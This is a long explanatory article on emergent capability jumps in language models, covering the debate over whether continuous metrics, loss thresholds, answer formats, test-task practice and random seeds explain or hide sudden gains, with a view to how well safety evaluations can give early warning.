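# Capability jumps that smooth continuous metrics fail to anticipate

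## What continuous metrics measure and what they are expected to predict

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. A continuous metric scores the model on a scale that can rise by small amounts, rather than as pass or fail. A capability jump is a rise from no success on a task to substantial success that the continuous metrics in use did not foreshadow. Developers and safety evaluators use these metrics to get early warning of new capabilities. If a future model could break into computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon, they would like to know while the current model still fails the test.

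OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of models from 2020, is the standard example of a jump. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI tested them on simple arithmetic problems written in plain English. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a large gap in accuracy between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest. The largest model solved two-digit problems reliably and three-digit problems usually, and it answered 25–26% of four-digit problems and 9–10% of five-digit problems correctly.

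*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots scores on a related benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against training compute. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would also score near zero. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of cases, from unscrambling words to answering exam questions in 57 subjects.

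### The scores and the terms around them

GPT-3 in these tests was a base model, which is a language model that has been pre-trained on text but not trained further. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. The pre-training loss is the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. For a single token, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0 if p is 1 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5. Loss is highly predictable, and Wei and colleagues point to scaling curves for it that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

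Loss is an average over all text, and four-digit sums are a tiny share of the text on the internet, so evaluators who care about one task use scores for that task. Answer likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer given the prompt. Partial credit measures the share of a task completed, such as software tests passed or milestones reached in a simulated break-in. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds, so a large k can reveal abilities that rarely show up in a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − q)^k, so a model with a pass@1 of 1% has a pass@100 of 63%.

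All of these numbers depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, sampling or light training. It can include building a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and a working loop. Post-training is all training after pre-training, mainly fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. (The report uses "post-training" more broadly than the definition above, to include extra computation at answer time.) Forecasts based on a base model's score therefore have to account for more later improvement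 than they did in 2020.

### The case for continuous metrics

Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer passes with probability p^10. That is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8, and 60% at p = 0.95, while the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 therefore removes only 1.5 wrong tokens but adds almost 50 points to the pass rate, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 3 and adds about 11 points. On a 100-question test, the p = 0.5 model would score zero about nine times in ten, although it gets half the tokens right on average.

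This is the core of the argument that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made against Wei and colleagues. They let the per-token error fall as a power law in the number of parameters N, and follow it through to the score:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

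Here ℓ is the loss per token, L is the length of the answer, and c > 0 and α < 0 are constants. Nothing in the model changes abruptly, yet on the usual plot (logarithmic in N) accuracy on long answers stays flat and then rises sharply. A linear score does not jump this way. One example is token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the model's answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls steadily as p rises. On this account, jumps result from metrics that transform the underlying error rate nonlinearly or discontinuously, tests too small to detect low success rates, and too few large models on the plot.

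Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the account on real outputs. They had the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance. When the team generated more test questions, they found that exact accuracy was above chance for every model, including the smallest, and fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

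Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those claims came from two of 39 metrics. One is exact string match, and the other gives 1 if the correct option of a multiple-choice question has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both metrics are very common ways to score a benchmark. Re-scoring is stronger evidence because it holds the model's outputs fixed. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They also produced jumps in small image classifiers, where nobody had reported any, by counting a success only when the network labelled several images in a row correctly.

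Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers can make many small improvements look like one jump. They also examined the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell as LaMDA models grew to about 27 billion parameters, even though the models' scores stayed at chance. They thought the problem remained, because they could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

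They also scored three tasks with written answers using BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for how closely an answer resembles the target text, and found the jump under all three metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BLEU and one form of ROUGE are themselves sharp. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the score zero. A three-word answer that matches the target perfectly scores zero because it contains no run of four words. This objection does not cover BLEURT, but it shows that a metric described as giving partial credit can still work much like a pass/fail test.

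The metric-choice account is now the usual textbook reply to claims of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a smooth, predictable power law underneath the jumpy scores. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they wrote that nothing in their paper shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

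### What the score has to measure

The p^10 example works because the smooth curve plots p, which also determines the pass rate, so the pass rate must rise when p does. Any forecast from a continuous metric assumes that the metric determines the outcome in this way, and that assumption can easily be false.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but assume independence as an approximation. Without that assumption, the same average per-token score is compatible with very different pass rates. Suppose the average is again p = 0.5 on a ten-token answer. If errors all occur together, so that each answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the model passes half the time. If the model always gets the first five tokens right and the last five wrong, it never passes. Independence gives a pass rate of 0.1%. Real tasks with one hard step are more like the case where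 the model fails after token five, and on such tasks partial credit can rise for a long time without bringing the model any closer to passing.

Wei and colleagues' own data contain an example involving answer likelihood. On the three multiple-choice tasks among their six, larger models assigned higher log-probabilities on average to both the correct and incorrect options. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, so that the average contains fewer very low values. Accuracy depends on the gap between the correct option and the incorrect ones, which opened only at the scale where accuracy rose. An evaluator who tracked only the likelihood of the correct option would have seen a smooth curve that mostly reflected something other than this gap.

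Partial credit gives a similar result on word unscrambling. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined this BIG-Bench task using token edit distance, the metric that had produced a smooth curve for arithmetic. The distance improved steadily with scale at first and then went flat, barely separated easy questions from hard ones, and correlated only loosely with exact match. This is not surprising, because each correct digit in a sum reflects part of the calculation, whereas a guess can share most of its letters with the hidden word even if the model has not found the word. On some tasks, continuous metrics themselves stay flat until pre-training loss falls below a certain level, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports for both answer likelihood and the Brier score.

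Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, the strongest recent work on the optimistic side. They start from the idea that a model can fail a task and yet, when shown a correct solution, rate its key steps as likely. They feed an expert's written solution through the model and record, at each token, the probability and rank of the expert's choice and how spread out the model's predictions were. They combine these measurements in different ways to produce 80 candidate metrics.

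The test covered 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. It measured the correlation between each metric's ranking of the models and their true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Loss on general web text reached a correlation of 0.36, while a learned combination of the new metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to fit it.

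That is a real improvement, and in a separate experiment their metrics roughly halved the error in extrapolating accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. But the approach has two limits as a warning system. First, the best single metric they could pick without seeing the target benchmark reached only 0.54, and an earlier method, which weights the likelihood of an expert's reasoning by the expert model's own confidence, reached 0.33. The useful signal was therefore spread over several measurements, and Patel and colleagues had to learn how to weight them from benchmarks with known results. Second, a model that reads an expert's solution always has the correct earlier steps in its context, so its score measures how well it continues a correct solution rather than how well it finds one on its own.

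The debate over emergence also mostly took for granted that only scale changes from one point on a curve to the next. This was true of the 2023 results from Schaeffer and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes within one family, on one task, prompted the same way. Safety evaluators now want the same kind of curve to cover other later changes, such as giving the model a code interpreter, letting it reason for an hour, or training it on the task, none of which the 2023 results address.

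### Finding the right metric in advance

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepted most of the mirage argument but thought it did not solve the forecasting problem. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the height of the jump grows steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and someone who measures height will anticipate the success.

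Barak argues that to succeed at a reasoning task, a model has to get many steps right in sequence, and one error can throw off everything after it. If the steps are known, one can measure the model's success rate on each and multiply the rates, as with the ten tokens. But for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts, "especially not before we solve the task". So even with a perfect forecast of a future model's loss, we may not be able to predict which new tasks the model will solve.

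CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. Arithmetic is about the easiest case for such metrics, because the digits of an answer are visible, equal in size and easy to grade. CSET's counterexample is a RAND experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. It is hard to name an easily measured, continuous score that would have predicted the scale at which a model starts to help such a team. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

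Despite Barak's objection, continuous metrics are still useful for tasks with known stages. Security professionals can list the stages of a network attack, for example, so partial credit for each stage is informative and worth collecting. The objection is strongest when one stage needs an idea nobody has written down, because credit for the other stages does not measure the chance of having that idea.

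### What a score of zero means

When the smooth scores are missing or suspect, evaluators count successes instead, and often find none. If the true success rate is q, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, the highest success rate consistent with n straight failures at 95% confidence. After 128 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, the pass rate of the p = 0.5 model above, takes about 3,000 straight failures.

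A 2.3% success rate is high for some uses. An attacker who can check for success and try again would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a zero of this kind in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a family of programming puzzles in a made-up language and tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had some post-training. Its pass@128 on 100 test puzzles was 0%. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. If every puzzle got its full 128 attempts, the 12,800 failures put the average success rate before training below about 0.023%. That is much tighter than the 2.3% bound for a single puzzle, but it applies only to the average. One puzzle could still have had a success rate of 2.3% if the other 99 had rates of zero.

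The bound also applies only to the procedure that produced the failures. Drawing 128 samples from one prompt tests that prompt 128 times, but does not test how the model would perform with a better prompt, a tool or a longer budget for reasoning. As CSET notes, evaluations can usually show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A failure can also be mistaken for a limit of the model's design. GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, when given a single example, scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

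A score of zero can therefore mean either that a capability is latent or that it is absent. A latent capability is one that the existing weights (the trained parameters) support and that elicitation can bring out without teaching the skill. An absent capability requires new learning because the existing weights do not support it. A better prompt or more samples might have revealed a latent capability, but they would not reveal an absent one in the same model, so a warning would have to come from knowing what further training can add. Counting failures does not distinguish the two cases, and in practice the line between eliciting a skill and teaching it is not always sharp.

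A model can start to succeed at a task in several ways without a prior rise in its smooth scores. It may learn the skill abruptly during pre-training. It may also begin to succeed, with no change to its weights, once it writes out its reasoning step by step or has tools and a scaffold. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples can teach it a task it used to fail, and reinforcement learning can do so even on tasks where the starting model never produced a correct attempt.

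## Tasks that stay at chance until pre-training loss falls below a threshold

Most charts of emergence plot a task score against model size or training compute. Neither is a very good measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach a lower pre-training loss than a large model trained on little. In 2022, Wei and colleagues instead plotted scores against loss, measured as prediction error on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. They used two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, and MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores still jumped, with the 7-billion-parameter models at chance in every subject area and the largest models far above it.

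*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, examines task performance mainly as a function of pre-training loss, using dozens of models trained for the study. It reports that performance on some tasks stays at chance until loss falls below a threshold. If such thresholds exist, a score can stay flat while the model steadily improves, and extrapolating that score would not predict the later rise.

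### One corpus and 31 models

Du and colleagues used the same text mixture (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture for every model. They trained three main models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in English and six counterparts in Chinese.

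Models with the same loss scored almost the same, regardless of size. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model late in training did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model early in training when their losses were equal. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against compute, the three main models followed separate curves on most tasks, so loss predicts scores better than compute does.

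On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell from the highest values measured. These datasets cover trivia, commonsense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three main models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU and roughly zero on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a number. Three BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities also showed a turning point.

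The evidence for a loss threshold of 2.2 comes from only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tasks. The four tasks are also more like two, since one is a translation of another and both exam benchmarks test similar things. Du and colleagues found that loss also predicted scores in two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia. But they couldn't test the threshold in either family, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

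### Why a falling Brier score can mean nothing

To test whether the choice of metric caused the jumps, Du and colleagues re-scored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the threshold and then rose, as accuracy did. But the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, began to improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task, and the arithmetic supports their argument.

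For one question with four options, the Brier score is

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - p_j)^2,$$

where p_j is the model's probability for option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not. Each letter is correct about a quarter of the time, so its average is 1.5. Neither model has used the question at all, yet one scores twice as well as the other.

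More generally, if a model gives the same four probabilities whatever the question, its expected Brier score is 0.5 + Σp_j². A model that always puts 70% on A and 10% on each of the others has an expected score of 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 1.02 to 0.75 just by losing a fixed preference for one letter. It can't get below 0.75 without using the question, so only a score below 0.75 shows that it has begun to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Du and colleagues' runs, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

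A model can score above 0.75 and still be more accurate than chance. One that is right 40% of the time and always fully confident scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is worse than a uniform guess. The probability of the correct option is a better check here because it averages 0.25 for a model that ignores the question, whichever letter the model favours. In these runs, it stayed at that level until loss reached the threshold.

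Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, because one plotted value looks too low otherwise. If so, uniform guessing scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model beats guessing on the four tasks shown. Much of the smooth improvement would then have come from small models becoming less overconfident.

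### From a loss threshold to a model size

On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues redefine emergence. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. This is the 2022 definition with loss in place of size. They write the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, as

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

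where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f is some function that rises as L falls. To connect this with model size, they use an earlier scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The model reaches the threshold when L(N) = η. Subtracting L∞ from both sides gives (N₀/N)^α = η − L∞. Taking the power 1/α and solving for N gives

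$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Models too small to bring pre-training loss below the threshold η score zero, and larger ones score above zero. If η is below L∞, the loss that models approach as they grow on a fixed amount of data, then increasing model size alone cannot bring the loss below η.

With the invented constants N₀ = 10 million, α = 0.1, L∞ = 1.7 and η = 2.2, the threshold size is 10 million × 0.5^(−10) = 10 million × 1,024, or about 10.2 billion parameters.

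| Parameters | Pre-training loss | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.49 | chance |
| 1 billion | 2.33 | chance |
| 10 billion | 2.20 (just above η) | chance |
| 100 billion | 2.10 | above chance |

An evaluator who tested the first three models would see the same score each time, even though size increased a hundredfold and the loss fell smoothly. A small error in the threshold η would also make the forecast of when a developer will cross it badly wrong. If the true threshold were 2.1 instead of 2.2, the required size would be about 95 billion parameters, nine times larger.

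A bigger problem is that the formula requires a value for η, and researchers have found η for a task only by watching a model cross it. The method could help a developer predict when its next model will match a rival's on a familiar benchmark, but it can't predict when a capability that no model has yet shown will appear, because η for that capability is unknown. Du and colleagues caution that further tipping points may not appear at larger scales.

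### Answering by letter as a separate skill

Du and colleagues think the four late tasks are harder. They point to RACE, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test with a prompt similar to MMLU's, on which scores improved from the start. This is a fair argument that the multiple-choice format alone doesn't cause the delay. But other teams have found that how an evaluator poses a multiple-choice question can determine whether a model scores above chance.

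Evaluators commonly pose a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. In the letter-based format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer texts, usually after adjusting for their length. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, notes that the letter-based format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text.

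To answer by letter, a model must connect the option it prefers with the symbol beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named this skill symbol binding. GPT-3 often failed at it. On one question, GPT-3 chose A when the first option was "Pizza", and still chose A when the researchers moved "French beans" to first place and pizza to last. On a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% by letter and up to 57.4% by cloze. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, did better by letter, scoring 83.0% compared with at most 65.6% by cloze.

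A model can learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter quite suddenly. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates this skill with a task that gives away the answer. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four lettered colours. On checkpoints of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, even though some of those checkpoints still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The same skill affects scores on MMLU. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that a related open model's letter-based scores began to rise only at around one trillion training tokens, and its developers used the cloze version of the benchmark to follow progress during training.

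*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same set of facts in several formats throughout one training run. The model became competent at completing sentences at step 70,000, at open questions at step 85,000, at ordinary multiple choice at step 99,000, and at negated multiple choice at step 868,000. An evaluator who used only negated multiple choice would not have detected this knowledge until almost 800,000 steps after the model could complete the sentences. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found a similar, milder effect on analogies and word prediction, where less demanding tests revealed the ability earlier in training.

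Work on model internals suggests a reason for the lag. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the eventual answer from the activations of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They could read the position of the chosen option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could read its letter only later, near the point where the model answers. When they shuffled the letters without moving the texts, the early signal still followed the text. If choosing an option and binding it to its letter are separate steps, a model could plausibly choose correctly and still fail the test. Luck may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) retrained small models from different random seeds and found that one cluster scored near 0% on MMLU because of a format failure.

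Cloze scoring is not the true measure of ability, because which format gives the higher score depends on the benchmark. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models and eight benchmarks, without giving the models worked examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. Many exam questions ask which of the following statements is true, and a model cannot sensibly answer that without seeing the list. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, the models averaged 70.8% by cloze and 34.4% by letter.

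HellaSwag is one of the eight datasets on which Du and colleagues saw steady improvement from the start. Yet when models must answer with the letter of an option, even recent ones average less than ten points above chance on it. A task's format, as well as its difficulty, therefore affects whether scores improve steadily or stay at chance until late. An evaluator looking for early warning would want both formats, because cloze scores rise sooner in weak models and letter-based scores better reflect what strong models can do.

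### How practice on similar questions moves the threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested what happens when small models get some practice. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and described accuracy with a simple bent line:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + a \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c_e)$$

C is pre-training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, a is the slope, and c_e is the point of emergence, where the line leaves chance. (Their full version adds a term for whether the developer trained the model after November 2023.)

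The team started from the observation that, at equal compute, newer models beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant examples, the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. They concluded that developers had begun to include more question-answering material in pre-training, which can happen without any test answers leaking. When the team rewrote HellaSwag and ARC, a science benchmark, as multiple-choice questions answered by letter, newer models pulled ahead on those too, although the generations had been level under cloze scoring.

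The preprint *Training on the Test Task* (2024) reports that practice made emergence begin at a smaller scale among the older models. Before practice, their MMLU accuracy began to rise above chance at about 10²² floating-point operations of pre-training compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M, or about 17 times less compute. The curve also became much easier to extrapolate. A straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after it.

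In the same preprint, accuracy on MMLU scaled more smoothly under cloze scoring, even though accuracy is all-or-nothing. Under the letter-based format, the Brier score, a continuous metric, still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations. Du and colleagues were therefore right that a continuous metric does not remove the turning point on MMLU, but much of what the models lacked below that point seems to have been practice with the format.

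The practice data make this reading fairly convincing for MMLU. They came from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks and contained about 100,000 examples and 30 million tokens, which is very little text from which to learn law, medicine and history. The small models probably already had some of the relevant knowledge, but the standard test could not show it. They presumably did not have much, since the new point of emergence is only where scores begin to rise above 25%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to use the shift to forecast emergence.

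### Why 2.2 is not a universal number

Pre-training loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.2, but one's tokenizer averages four bytes of text per token and the other's averages three (invented figures). Dividing this loss by ln 2 and then by the number of bytes per token gives 0.79 bits per byte for the first model and 1.06 for the second. The first model therefore predicts the text considerably better, even though its loss per token is the same.

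Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different corpora and tokenizers are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on the same public text with a correction for vocabulary. This accounts for differences in tokenizer but not fully for differences in corpus. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between loss on one body of text and loss on another shifted substantially when the pre-training data changed, but only slightly with the tokenizer and hardly at all with the architecture. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the shared text and still differ in how well they predict the material that matters for a given task.

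Later experiments mostly support loss as a predictor when the data stay similar. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models on artificial sequences and tested several abilities, such as resuming a sequence seen earlier in the prompt. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired them at nearly the same loss. The one exception was the smallest model, whose curve for one ability was off by about 0.02. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against loss on held-out text, in bits per byte, for several model scales and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. All the runs fell on a single curve. But scores on its accuracy benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and RACE, rise early anyway, so the agreement is weak evidence about thresholds.

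Loss has failed more clearly as a predictor of task performance when the architecture changes. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design that Du and colleagues had left out. Among models with identical training loss, those that did more computation per token were more accurate on reasoning tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

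These results are compatible with the finding in *LLMs on the Line* that architecture barely matters, because that paper compared losses with losses, while the other two papers compared losses with task performance. Models whose loss curves agree can still perform differently on tasks, even after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar pre-training loss sometimes differed in reasoning accuracy after fine-tuning. A developer can reasonably use a loss threshold within one model family, but applying it to a rival's model or to a new design of its own is much riskier.

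### The maths problems

GSM8K is harder for critics of the threshold account to explain. The model writes out its reasoning and then a number, so it doesn't have to read a list of options or match its answer to a letter. The multiple-choice format therefore can't explain why Du and colleagues' models stayed near zero on GSM8K until the loss reached 2.2.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that practice moved the threshold here too, with results similar to those for MMLU. However, the practice data were very different, with about 600,000 mathematical examples and 200 million tokens. That is enough to teach a model a good deal of school arithmetic, so the earlier rise does not show that the small models already had the skill. They could equally have learned it quickly during practice.

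The metric explanation has also not been ruled out for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues applied their continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks. A solution takes several steps and the grader checks only the final number, so the argument about multiplying per-step success rates applies. The test set also has only 1,319 problems, so a model with a true success rate of 0.01% would usually score zero.

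Continuous scores do change while accuracy is still at chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answer, which is its negative log-likelihood divided by its length in bytes. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio, roughly the spread between models relative to random fluctuation in their scores, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The gains were largest on tasks that small models cannot do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* likewise found the measure informative at scales where GSM8K accuracy is near zero.

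But that second result also shows why such a score may give poor warning. For a group of tasks including GSM8K, the bits per byte of the correct answer could be predicted from loss on general text alone, whatever the training setup. If that holds, the score tells an evaluator who already tracks the loss little more about when correct answers will begin. Written solutions contain a lot of ordinary prose, and a model can get better at predicting it without getting better at choosing the next calculation. Testing whether GSM8K has a real threshold would require sampling many attempts per problem from checkpoints on both sides of a loss of 2.2, to see whether the success rate climbs gradually from a tiny value or stays at zero until the loss falls to that level.

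## Abrupt learning during pre-training

A developer who knows a task's loss threshold can rule out models too weak for the task, but a model that clears the threshold may still lack the skill. This is partly because training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can reach almost the same pre-training loss and still produce models with different skills.

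Charts of emergence usually show one training run per model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and three colleagues trained small transformers with 200 random seeds per size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. In the addition task, models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group. When the team drew curves using one run per size, some jumped and others rose in nearly a straight line, even though all the models had the same training data.

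### How gradual odds produce a sudden jump

Suppose that failed runs score 2%, successful runs score 90%, and only the chance of success changes with model size (all invented figures).

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean over many runs | One series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% |
| 4 | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 77% | 90% |

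The mean score is 2 + 88q, where q is the chance of success, and it rises by 13 to 18 points at each step. A developer who trains one model of each size does not see this mean. About one time in five, the developer's scores match the last column exactly, and about 54% of the time there is a single clean jump somewhere in the series. Nearly all the other series go up and come back down.

The most common score also jumps, from 2% to 90%, at the size where success becomes more likely than failure. Zhao and colleagues saw this in their addition models, where the most common accuracy jumped at a certain width or depth while the mean accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually.

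The one exception to the gradual trend was that highly successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, when models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, single-layer models never succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the skill, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A skill can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which it appears in a single series of runs.

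The smaller size matters more for early warning, but finding it is expensive. If 10% of runs succeed, a developer needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success, and nobody trains 22 copies of a frontier model. The 95% bound on success rates from repeated failures also applies to training runs, but after a single failed run it does not rule out a recipe that succeeds 19 times in 20.

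### Whether the two groups are real

A score that rises steeply with model quality could split one group of runs into two by pushing slightly weaker models towards 0% and slightly stronger ones towards 100%. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues re-scored the models with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each test sequence, averaged over sequences. The two groups remained. This is good evidence that the steep score didn't create the split, because loss has no ceiling at which bad models would cluster. They chose the worst token because errors were rare, and an average over all tokens would have hidden them. An evaluator who tracked average loss per token could therefore have missed the split.

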